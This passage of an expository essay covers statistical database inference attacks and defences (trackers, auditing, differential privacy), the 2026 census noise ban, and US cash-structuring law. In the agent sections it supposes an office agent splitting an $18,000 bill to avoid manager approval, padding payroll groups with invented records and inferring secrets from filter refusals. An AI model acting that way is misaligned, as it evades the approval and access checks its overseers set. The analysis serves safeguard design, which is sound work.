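Friedman and Hoffman proposed that the system should also check the groups a query implies. When a user asks about male engineers, for example, the system would count the female engineers, find only one, and refuse to answer. Of all the checks on a single query, this one comes closest to anticipating the subtraction. But the number of groups to check grows quickly. Even if users may join attributes only with AND, a formula with *m* attributes implies up to 2*ᵐ* groups, or 1,024 for ten attributes. Denning and Schlörer say that the check usually protects the data, but not always.

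### Limiting the overlap between queries

Trackers depend on pairs of query sets that are nearly the same. The ten engineers and the nine male engineers, for example, have nine people in common. A system could therefore compare each new query with those it has already answered, and refuse it if it shares more than *r* records with any of them. The system would then have to keep a record of past queries instead of checking each query alone.

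Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. They considered sums over groups of exactly *k* records, and a user who already knows *l* of the values. To learn one more value, the user needs at least

1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*

queries. The reasoning is short. A query that includes the target also includes *k* − 1 other people. The user knows at most *l* of their values, so at least *k* − (*l* + 1) unknown values have to be cancelled by other queries. Each further query shares at most *r* people with the first and so can cancel at most *r* of those values.

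If each query covers a group of five, any two groups may share only one person, and the user starts out knowing nobody's salary, the user needs at least 1 + 4/1 = 5 queries to work out one person's salary. If two groups may share two people, the minimum falls to three. Adam and Wortmann judge that for typical values this minimum is not a practical obstacle.

The bound only rules out attacks that use fewer queries, but Dobkin and colleagues also constructed attacks that work. With *r* = 1 and no prior knowledge, 2*k* − 1 queries are enough if the database has at least *k*² − *k* + 1 records. For groups of five, that is nine queries and 21 people, and the payroll has 40. The user arranges 20 colleagues of the target in a grid of four rows and five columns. Four queries return the total of each row. Five more return the total of each column plus the target, so these groups also have five people.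 No two of the nine groups share more than one person. The column queries together count every colleague once and the target five times, so the user subtracts the row totals and divides by five.

This attack assumes that users can list the people they want in each group. In most online systems, they can only describe a group by its attributes, and Denning points out that this may make the right groups much harder to assemble, especially by hand. Dobkin and colleagues give an example where it is not hard. Users can group nine political donors only by industry, party, region and the favour the administration showed them. Each of the twelve possible totals covers three donors, and together the totals reveal what every donor gave.

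Limiting overlap also fails for more practical reasons, the first being that it blocks ordinary research. Analysts routinely ask for the total of a whole population and then for the total of the men or the women in it, and these groups overlap. If the system releases a figure for the entire database, it must refuse nearly every other query. Denning and Schlörer dismiss the control for this reason as having "no practical interest".

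It also requires the system to keep a history of each user's queries. The system has to compare each new query set with all the earlier ones, and each comparison may require scanning the whole database. Dobkin and colleagues note that limiting both the overlap and the number of queries would protect the data. But in the payroll example, with groups of five and an overlap of one, each user could then ask only four questions in total.

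Keeping a separate query history for each user does not stop users who cooperate. If one person asks about all ten engineers and a colleague asks about the nine men, neither history contains an overlap. One person with two accounts can do the same. A shared history would reveal the overlap, but then one analyst's question could prevent another from asking a reasonable one.

Users' outside knowledge weakens the control further. In the formula, every value a user already knows reduces the number that other queries have to cancel. An employee who knows her own salary and those of two colleagues has *l* = 3, so the guaranteed minimum for groups of five drops from five queries to two. A system can't record what users learn outside it, and Denning notes that designers often assume the worst case.

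Some disclosures even depend on a small overlap. Denning describes two groups of students that share only one member, Allen. Each group has a median grade of 3.4, and no two students have the same grade. The student with the 3.4 must therefore be in both groups, so it must be Allen.

### Watching users instead of refusing them

In 1976 Schlörer proposed threat monitoring, in which the system checks a user's queries for signs of an attack. He expected it to block most attempts to retrieve complete records. Combined with small changes to the answers, he expected it to make attacks possible but not worth the effort, though honest users would lose some information. Denning and Schlörer later suggested that designers could relax other controls if a log showed whether someone had tried to obtain restricted data. Later, more exact auditing methods grew out of the same idea of keeping a history of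 queries.

Size limits and logs are still used together. DataSHIELD is a platform that lets researchers analyse health data without copying it from the hospitals and institutes that hold it. By default, it refuses to return a table if any cell represents fewer than three observations, or to create a subset with fewer than three rows (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, *DataSHIELD*, 2025). It also keeps a permanent log of analysts' commands so that data holders can investigate a disclosure built up over several steps. *‘dstidyverse’* (2025), which describes an add-on for the platform, warns that the old attack is still a concern, because an analyst could create a subset with one row fewer than the original data and compare the summary statistics of the two. The log may identify the analyst, but only after the analyst has learned the missing row's value.

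### Thresholds on an agent's actions

Users and agents can get around a threshold on single actions by combining actions that each stay within it. The payroll user subtracts one permitted answer from another, and the office agent splits an $18,000 bill into four permitted payments. Tightening the threshold hurts honest users sooner than it stops the others. If the company lowered its approval limit from $5,000 to $1,000, managers would have to approve many routine invoices, while an agent could still pay the $18,000 bill in 19 parts.

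Agents also remove some of the practical obstacles that protected older databases. Denning thought a database might be safe from the more complex attacks if people had to work out the queries by hand. An agent that can write and run code could plan the nine queries of the grid attack in seconds. A company that gives several agents access to the same payroll, or starts each session with an empty history, also makes unintended collusion possible.

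Hoffman observed in 1977 that a user who can add records can also defeat a size limit by padding a small group with invented people. Denning did not consider this a serious threat in systems where statistical users can only read. But a company might well give one agent the tools both to query the payroll and to enter new employees. Four invented employees with known salaries would bring a group of one up to the minimum of five.

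The comparison holds only for tools that return numbers an agent can add and subtract exactly, such as account balances, stock levels or the number of confidential files that match a search. Most of what agents read is more like the calendars and invoices that pointed to the acquisition. No formula gives the number of such documents an agent can safely read, so a designer can't set a limit the way Dobkin and colleagues could for sums.

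## Query auditing, added noise and privacy budgets

In query auditing, the system refuses a new query if its answer, combined with all the earlier answers, would let a user calculate one person's value. Under a limit on overlap, the system compares the new query with each earlier query separately.

### Auditing sums as equations

In a hypothetical payroll of four people, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev earn *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Users may ask for the total of any two salaries, and each answer gives them a linear equation.

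| Query | Equation | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | *a* + *b* = $140,000 | Answer |
| Ben and Cara | *b* + *c* = $130,000 | Answer |
| Cara and Dev | *c* + *d* = $120,000 | Answer |
| Ana and Dev | *a* + *d* = $130,000 | Answer |
| Ana and Cara | *a* + *c* = $150,000 | Refuse |

After the third answer, users have three equations for four unknowns. Nobody's salary is certain, because the three totals would not change if Ana and Cara each earned $1,000 more and Ben and Dev each earned $1,000 less. The fourth answer adds no information, because users can already calculate *a* + *d* as (*a* + *b*) − (*b* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*). The fifth would reveal all four salaries. A user could calculate (*a* + *b*) − (*b* + *c*) + (*a* + *c*) = 2*a*, which makes Ana's salary $80,000, and then work out the other three from the totals.

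Chin and Özsoyoğlu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, turned this into a system called Audit Expert. It stores each answered query as a row of numbers with one column per person: 1 for each person the query covers and 0 for everyone else. It then simplifies the rows by adding and subtracting multiples of them, as in solving simultaneous equations by hand. If a simplified row has only one non-zero entry, the answers determine that person's value, so the system refuses any query that would produce such a row.

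Processing each new query takes at most on the order of *N*² steps, where *N* is the number of records. That is about 1,600 steps for the office's 40-person payroll, but a trillion for a hospital with a million patients. The system never stores more than *N* − 1 rows, because *N* independent equations would determine every salary. Users can therefore get at most 39 independent answers about the 40 staff, however many queries they send. Once they have 39, they could work out any further answer the system gives from the ones they already have.

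An auditor stops both trackers and the nine-query grid attack that gets past a limit on overlap. It would answer any eight of the nine queries and refuse the last. It also restricts honest users less, since an analyst can get the total for all staff and then the total for the men, which an overlap limit would forbid.

But the auditor's refusals depend on the order of the queries. In the small payroll, the total for Ana and Cara would have been harmless as the first query, and the auditor refuses it only because of what other people asked earlier. One user's routine questions can therefore permanently block another's. Outside knowledge is a problem here too. If Ana is the user, she already knows her own salary, so the first answer gives her Ben's, the second Cara's and the third Dev's. A designer could add a row for each salary a user already knows, but would have to guess which ones those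 are.

Sums are easier to audit when the values can be any number than when they are yes-or-no facts. A single count of yes-or-no facts can reveal many values. If the count shows that no one in a group of ten has had a disciplinary warning, it reveals the answer for all ten, although one equation with ten unknowns would normally determine none of them. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that deciding whether a set of such counts determines anyone's value is coNP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. They found a fast method for groups defined by a range of one attribute, such as age, but proved that the problem is hard again when groups are defined by ranges of two attributes. Chin had shown in 1986 that auditing a mixture of sums and maximums is also hard. These results describe the worst case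 as databases grow, and a modern solver could probably audit counts for 40 people easily.

### Refusals that leak

A refusal can reveal the fact the auditor is protecting. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gives an example, adapted here to salaries. A user asks for the total salary of three people and gets $240,000, then asks for the highest of the three salaries. If the highest is more than $80,000, the answer doesn't show who earns it, so the auditor has no reason to refuse. The highest can't be less than $80,000, because the three salaries would then total less than $240,000. The auditor therefore refuses only when the highest is exactly $80,000, and a user who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the refusal that all three people earn $80,000.

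The leak arises because the auditor looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. A simulatable auditor decides using only the earlier queries and answers and the new query. It refuses if any answer consistent with that history would determine someone's value. In the example, $80,000 is a possible highest salary, so the auditor refuses the question whatever the three people earn. The user could have predicted the refusal, so learns nothing from it.

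Audit Expert is already simulatable when salaries can be any number, since its decision depends on who is in each group and not on the amounts. For other kinds of data, requiring simulatability can make an auditor much less useful. Suppose a user asks how many of the three people in the legal team have had a warning. The answer could be zero, which would reveal that none of them has had one, so a simulatable auditor must refuse. The same reasoning applies to every group, so the auditor can't answer even the first question about warnings.

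Kenthapadi and colleagues also saw that a rule against exact disclosure is too weak. If Ben and Dev together earn $61,000 and the company pays nobody less than $30,000, each earns between $30,000 and $31,000. An auditor that checks only for exact disclosure would still release the total. They proposed a stricter test, under which the answers must not much change the probability that a person's value lies in any given small range. They showed that a simulatable auditor can apply this test to sums, although the designer must first assume how the values are distributed.

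### Answers from random samples

A system can also answer every query but make the answers slightly wrong. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Denning proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the matching records. The system might include each record with a probability of 90%. Whether it includes a record depends on the record and the wording of the query, so a user who repeats a query gets the same answer.

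This spoils the subtraction that trackers depend on. Exact averages for the office's ten engineers ($100,000) and the nine men among them ($98,000) revealed the one woman's salary of $118,000. If the sample for all engineers omits a man who earns $130,000, and the sample for male engineers omits one who earns $70,000, the system reports averages of $96,667 and $101,500. The user multiplies by ten and by nine, subtracts, and concludes that the woman earns about $53,000. Each average is within 4% of the exact figure, but the error in the difference is more than half of her actual salary.

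The weakness is that a user can ask the same question in different words. "Engineers hired before 2022 or in 2022 or later" describes all engineers, but the different wording gives a new sample. The average of many such answers approaches the true value, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. A short program can generate thousands of equivalent queries.

### How much noise is enough

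In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) found a limit that applies to any method of making answers inexact. Their database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether they have had a warning. A user may ask how many people in any group have the bit set, and the system may change each count by up to some maximum error.

In this attack, now known as a reconstruction attack, the user asks about many random groups, then uses a linear program to find a list of *n* values between 0 and 1 that agrees with every answer to within the maximum error. The user then rounds each value to 0 or 1. If the maximum error is much smaller than √*n*, the resulting list is almost certainly correct for nearly everyone. The number of queries needed grows only slightly faster than *n*.

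For example, suppose a candidate list covering 10,000 people is wrong about 1,000 of them, 500 in each direction. A random group contains about half of those 1,000, and the two kinds of mistake do not cancel exactly, so the list's count for the group typically differs from the true count by about 16. If the system's answers are never off by more than two or three, a few random groups are enough to rule out this list. The same happens to every other list with many mistakes.

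So a system that answers this many queries needs errors on the order of √*n*. That means errors of about 100 for 10,000 people, or 1%, and about six for the office's 40 staff, or 15%, so noise distorts answers proportionally more in small databases. If a user has unlimited time and can ask about every possible group, the errors must grow in proportion to *n*, which makes the answers useless.

Dinur and Nissim showed that privacy is easier to protect when a system limits the number of queries. Noise somewhat above the square root of that number can then be enough. The more queries such a system allows, the less accurate its answers have to be.

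### Differential privacy and its budget

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006) made that supply measurable in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Their definition, which became known as differential privacy, compares two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method of answering, *M*, satisfies the definition with privacy loss ε if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

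Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Changing one person's data can't make any output more than *e*^ε times as likely. This factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1. Suppose a colleague thinks it equally likely that Ana earns $80,000 or $120,000. After seeing answers with a total ε of 1, the colleague can be at most 73% sure of either figure. This holds whatever else the colleague knows, so the designer no longer has to guess what users have learned elsewhere.

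The usual method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1. For the average of 40 salaries capped at $200,000, Δ is $200,000/40 = $5,000.

Privacy losses add up across queries. If the system draws fresh noise for each answer, the probabilities multiply, and so do the limits on them: *e*^ε₁ × *e*^ε₂ = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂). The sum is valid even when a user chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. A privacy budget is a fixed limit on this sum. If a budget of ε = 1 is split equally among ten queries, each query gets ε = 0.1, and its noise is ten times as large as it would be if that query used the whole budget. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise.

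| Question | One query at ε = 1 | Each of ten queries at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff with a warning | 1.4 | 14 |
| Average salary of 40 staff | $7,100 | $71,000 |
| Average salary of 40,000 staff | $7.10 | $71 |

The average salary in the office is $75,000, so noise of $71,000 would make the answer worthless. The same privacy budget would work very well for a company with 40,000 staff.

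An attacker can still ask the same question many times and average the answers, but each repetition uses up budget, so the attacker runs out of queries before the noise averages away. Users who pool their answers gain nothing if they share one budget, but two users with separate budgets of 1 have a combined limit of 2. The system has to stop answering when the budget runs out. This refusal reveals nothing about the data as long as the amount of budget each query uses does not depend on the answer.

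For long series of queries, adding up the ε values overstates the privacy loss. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries if one accepts a tiny probability, δ, that the limit fails. For 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01 each, addition gives 10, while their formula gives about 1.8 with δ set to one in a million. Their formula gives no improvement for the ten queries in the table.

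### The US census and its ban on noise

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed tables about small areas, but the law forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, it protected those answers partly by swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas. It later tested whether outsiders could reconstruct the 2010 records from the published tables.

The Bureau's researchers treated the tables as a system of equations, much as a query auditor would, and used software to find records that fitted them. This produced a list of about 309 million people with their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. According to a 2021 court declaration by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, 46% of these records matched the confidential ones exactly. By linking the list to commercial databases that contained names, the researchers could re-identify more than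 52 million people, about 17% of the population, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, they simulated random guessing and found that it would produce most of the reported matches. A guess that someone on a block is a 34-year-old woman is often right because the block has many residents. Abowd and colleagues answered in 2023 with a narrower result. For 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could prove from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect. Within those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. This is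 stronger evidence than the earlier figure of 52 million, because a guess based on the neighbours would be wrong for these people.

For the 2020 census the Bureau adopted differential privacy. It added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. It left the state population totals exact, since these determine how many seats each state has in Congress, but the noise affected the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts.

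Early test versions alarmed many users of the data. Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, found that the noise made it impossible to draw districts with populations as equal as the courts require, and that it biased the counts depending on an area's racial and partisan make-up. They could still predict voters' race from names and addresses as accurately as with the 2010 data. Differential privacy does not prevent that kind of inference, which relies on the general make-up of a neighbourhood and would work just as well if any one resident had not answered.

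The Bureau responded by raising the budget, ε, for the final redistricting data on people to 17.14, up from 10.3 in a test version a few months earlier. The factor *e*^17.14 is about 28 million, so the formal guarantee does very little on its own to limit what an attacker could learn. However, the Bureau divided this budget among many tables and levels of geography, and each block count still received noticeable noise. Alabama sued to stop the new system but failed, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

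On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned adding noise to statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its administrative order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), states that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The order makes coarsening the preferred protection, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. It permits suppression, the withholding of particular values, only "as a last resort".

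The order makes accurate and objective information the department's main goal, but does not explain why noise threatens accuracy more than rounding does. According to NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office, officials argued in public remarks that advanced noise methods are hard to explain and so erode trust in the statistics. A department spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes the order as a response to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

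Professional associations objected within two weeks. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organisations of researchers and data users jointly predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) adds that modern methods often give more accurate figures than rounding. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order would bring protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau's own simulated attacks had shown to be too weak.

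The mathematics supports the critics on the main point, because Dinur and Nissim's limit applies to every kind of error, including rounding. The Bureau can publish as many tables as before only if it rounds them heavily enough to prevent reconstruction, and it must publish fewer figures if it wants them to be more precise. Suppression doesn't avoid the problem either. Readers can recover a single withheld cell by subtracting the other cells from the total, so the agency has to withhold more cells.

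The department has a better case on transparency, because readers can see the uncertainty in a figure given as "1,200 to 1,300" but not in a noisy 1,237. The Bureau can publish the distribution of the noise it adds, but later adjustments to the 2020 counts made the errors in the final figures hard to describe.

What counts as noise is partly open to interpretation. Jarosz, Lee and Dick's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports on a panel where Bureau officials said the ban covers swapping, differential privacy and most uses of synthetic data. Random subsampling and probabilistic rounding remain allowed because they leave individual records intact. A method like Denning's random-sample queries might therefore still be lawful.

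The clearest effect so far has been delay. In August the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its main source of local statistics between censuses. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested in September that the delay was indefinite. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports that the estimates came out on 29 October, the first from the survey under the new policy. The Census Bureau (2026) set the population threshold at 65,000 for the full estimates and 20,000 for a supplementary set. Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates, which the Census Bureau (2026) now hopes to release in January 2027. These combine several years of data, so noise will disappear from them only gradually, and the first estimates entirely free of it are due for 2029.

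Greater losses may follow. Officials at the August panel confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets, according to attendees' notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The Bureau is seeking a new way to protect its county-level business statistics. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and will hardly change. Small places could lose the most, and APDU notes that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 people.

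The Bureau must also redesign its plans for the 2030 census, and it intends to publish a trial version of the data in mid-2027. Jarosz and colleagues note that the Bureau's last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block-level figures for only some areas. They also cite leaked planning documents in which the order is a reason to drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 questionnaire. Bureau officials deny that the order had political aims.

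### Histories and budgets for agents

The office payroll is small enough to audit exactly, but too small for added noise to be practical. The company could put an auditor between the database and everyone who queries it. The auditor has to keep one query history for the whole database rather than a separate one for each session, or an agent could ask the two questions that reveal Ana's salary in different sessions.

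A large company could set a privacy budget instead, but agents would use it up quickly. A human analyst with ten queries thinks before running each one, while an agent may run dozens just to find out what a table contains. Once the budget is gone, the human analysts can't ask anything either. The company could reserve part of the budget for each group of users, but everyone's answers would then be noisier.

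Refusals can also reveal information when the data isn't numerical. Suppose a filter lets the office agent read the chief executive's calendar but blocks any entry connected with the secret acquisition. If the agent can read every trip except the three to one small city, it has learned which trips matter. To avoid this, the filter would have to refuse by a rule that doesn't depend on the content, such as blocking all of the chief executive's travel. The agent could then no longer book the chief executive's flights.

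Auditing and differential privacy both need someone to say in advance what is secret. An auditor protects a particular column, such as salary. Differential privacy protects whatever depends on one record, and its guarantee weakens when a secret affects several records. If five records, such as calendar entries, bookings and bills, point to the acquisition, a budget of ε = 1 per record lets the five together change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to *e*⁵, or about 148. A designer could protect the five as a unit if they knew which records belonged together, but the company doesn't know that until the deal takes shape.

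A system can add 14 to a count and tell users how large the errors usually are, but there is no comparable way to add a little noise to free text, such as an email or a law firm's bill. Replacing true details with false ones, as Wen and Li did with interviews, makes the text factually wrong. A company could use a language model to score how much each document reveals and add up the scores. The total might be a useful warning sign, but unlike a sum of ε values, it would not limit what a reader could infer.

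Adding noise doesn't work in the invoice task, because a company that owes a vendor $4,500 has to pay exactly $4,500. A payment history helps, because the company can keep an exact total of its payments to each vendor and ask a manager to approve the next one when the total passes $5,000. But no one can tell from the amounts alone whether anyone was trying to avoid approval.

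## The US law against splitting cash transactions

US law has two rules for people who move cash in small amounts. One requires a customer's transactions to be added up whatever the reason for them, and the other makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

### The duty to report, and the rule for adding up

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. Regulations from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) require a bank to file a currency transaction report (CTR) for every deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer involving more than $10,000 in cash. The Treasury may raise this threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The bank must verify the name and address of the person at the counter and record whom that person is acting for, but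 the customer doesn't have to file anything.

Without an aggregation rule, a customer could keep this duty from applying by splitting the cash between two visits to the bank. The rule (31 CFR 1010.313) therefore treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 received or paid out in one business day. All of a bank's US branches count as one institution. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

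Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 at one branch on Monday morning and $5,000 at another branch that afternoon. Each deposit is below the threshold, but they total $11,000, so the bank must file a CTR if it knows that both are hers, whatever her reason for making two trips. The bank would also have to file if she put $4,000 in the night safe on Friday and another $4,000 on Saturday, then deposited $4,000 on Monday, because all three deposits count as Monday's.

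The rule does not cover a customer who spreads cash deposits over several days. If the owner deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank takes in $19,800 and files no CTR.

### The offence of structuring

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, attempting to do so or helping someone else do so. It also forbids causing a bank to fail to file a required report or to file a false one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

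The definition of structuring is very broad, and only the person's purpose limits the offence. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of US banking regulators' manual for bank examiners, quotes the definition from the regulations, under which a person can structure transactions with cash "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner". The eCFR's *Structured transactions* shows that the prohibition was in force in August 2026.

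The Monday and Wednesday deposits may therefore be legal or a crime. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that a bank doesn't add together deposits from different business days when deciding whether to file a CTR, but that the deposits are still structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report. FFIEC uses almost the same example to warn banks not to assume that such deposits are structuring, and tells them to look at the customer's history and other information first. A bank that has reason to suspect structuring may have to file a suspicious activity report.

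| Cash deposits | Must a bank file a CTR? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,000 on Monday, at two branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows they are for one person | Only if the purpose was to avoid a CTR |
| $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, at one bank | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid a CTR |
| $6,000 at each of two banks on Monday | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid a CTR |
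| $2,000, divided into four deposits of $500 | No | No, because the whole sum needed no CTR |

A customer who knows about CTRs but not about aggregation may split a sum into smaller transactions on the same day and trigger a report anyway. Investigators call this imperfect structuring, and it is still an offence.

### How Congress came to forbid splitting

At first no statute expressly forbade customers to split their transactions. Prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from a federal agency and causing someone else to commit an offence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) recounts how courts disagreed about this use of those laws. In 1983 one federal appeals court accepted such a charge against a defendant who had allegedly concealed about $185,200 by buying some 21 cashier's cheques, which a bank draws on its own funds, for less than $10,000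 each and under various names. In 1985 and 1986 three other decisions rejected such charges, on the ground that the law imposed no duty to refrain from structuring or that it covered only limited forms of it.

Congress closed the gap in October 1986 by making structuring an offence. In a Senate committee's example, someone with $18,000 in cash buys two cashier's cheques for $9,000 each, at two banks or on two days. The buyer is liable only if the aim is to prevent a report.

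A gambling debt soon brought the law before the Supreme Court. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him the casino had to report cash payments over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

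The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought $9,500 cheques, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one each, and cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with these cheques. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that this didn't matter, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that, because the offence already required a purpose of evading reports, "willfully" had to require something more, which the majority concluded was knowledge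 that structuring is illegal.

Ginsburg rejected the government's argument that ordinary people do not structure cash innocently. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might split transactions because they fear that a report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed out that the law often allows people to split payments. In 1873, for example, the Court had said that someone could pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty.

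Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent relied on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He argued that anyone who splits transactions for the purpose of evading a report already knows that the government wants the information and intends to withhold it. Ten federal appeals courts had read the statute this way. Blackmun also rejected the comparison with taxes. Tax law has many thresholds that people are expected to plan around, but evading a cash report defeats the report's whole purpose. He predicted that the majority's reading would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct.

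Blackmun was right about the cases then in progress. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, so prosecutors had to drop many cases. People already convicted began to file large numbers of petitions with the courts. In September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress gave the offence its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully".

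### Inferring purpose from a pattern

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), lists what the government must now prove: that the person structured transactions, knew that banks have to report cash transactions over $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. The government need not prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from crime.

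Investigators infer purpose because they can rarely observe it. TIGTA examined warrant applications and similar documents from 235 investigations in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized money for structuring.

| Contents of the document | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several transactions on one day | 64% |
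| Interviews with bank employees | 40% |
| Some transactions over $10,000 | 29% |
| Interviews with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

An honest business, such as a shop that takes in about $9,000 in cash every day, could also produce the patterns in the first three rows. Bank employees can provide better evidence. If a teller remembers that a customer took back some of the cash on hearing about the form, that suggests the customer knew the rule and wanted to avoid it. The transactions over $10,000 are evidence against structuring, because a customer who sometimes triggers a report is probably not trying hard to avoid one.

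Investigators usually seized owners' money before asking about their purpose. Of 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, 210 took place after the seizure, and in most of these the owner did not yet know about it. In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping below the limit.

Some owners had an explanation that investigators could not infer from the pattern alone, such as a restriction in an insurance policy or the need for cash to buy stock. The reviewers counted 54 reasonable explanations of this kind and found evidence that investigators had considered or checked only 11 of them.

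### Seizures of lawful money

The government can take structured money without convicting anyone. In civil forfeiture, a judge issues a seizure warrant if there is probable cause to believe that someone structured the money. If the owner contests the seizure, the government has to show only that structuring is more likely than not.

The IRS used this power heavily in the early 2010s. Carole Hinders often made small deposits because she ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. The Hirsch brothers on Long Island supplied snacks to convenience stores, which often paid them in cash. The IRS seized both businesses' bank accounts, including more than $446,000 from the Hirsches, and charged none of the owners with a crime. They eventually got their money back, according to *Beyond Taxes* by the Institute for Justice, which represented them. Andrew Clyde, a gun shop owner, spent about $100,000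 on lawyers and still had to give up $50,000 of the $950,000 the IRS had seized, according to The Daily Signal's *A Promising Proposal to Stop Wrongful Seizure of Assets*.

To check how common such cases were, TIGTA drew a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 with civil seizures based mainly on structuring. It could determine the source of the money in 278 of them, and in 252 of those (91%) it found no sign that the money came from crime. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the remaining 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

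The 91% figure does not cover all structuring cases, because the sample excluded those that the government pursued mainly as money laundering or only through criminal proceedings. Most of the owners interviewed had admitted to structuring. The seizures therefore hurt both people whose ordinary banking looked like structuring and people who had in fact avoided the reports but apparently had no other crime to hide.

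Only one of the 252 owners pursued a case until a judge decided it, and she won because the government had filed too late. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on. In at least 37 investigations, the government appeared to offer not to prosecute as part of a settlement.

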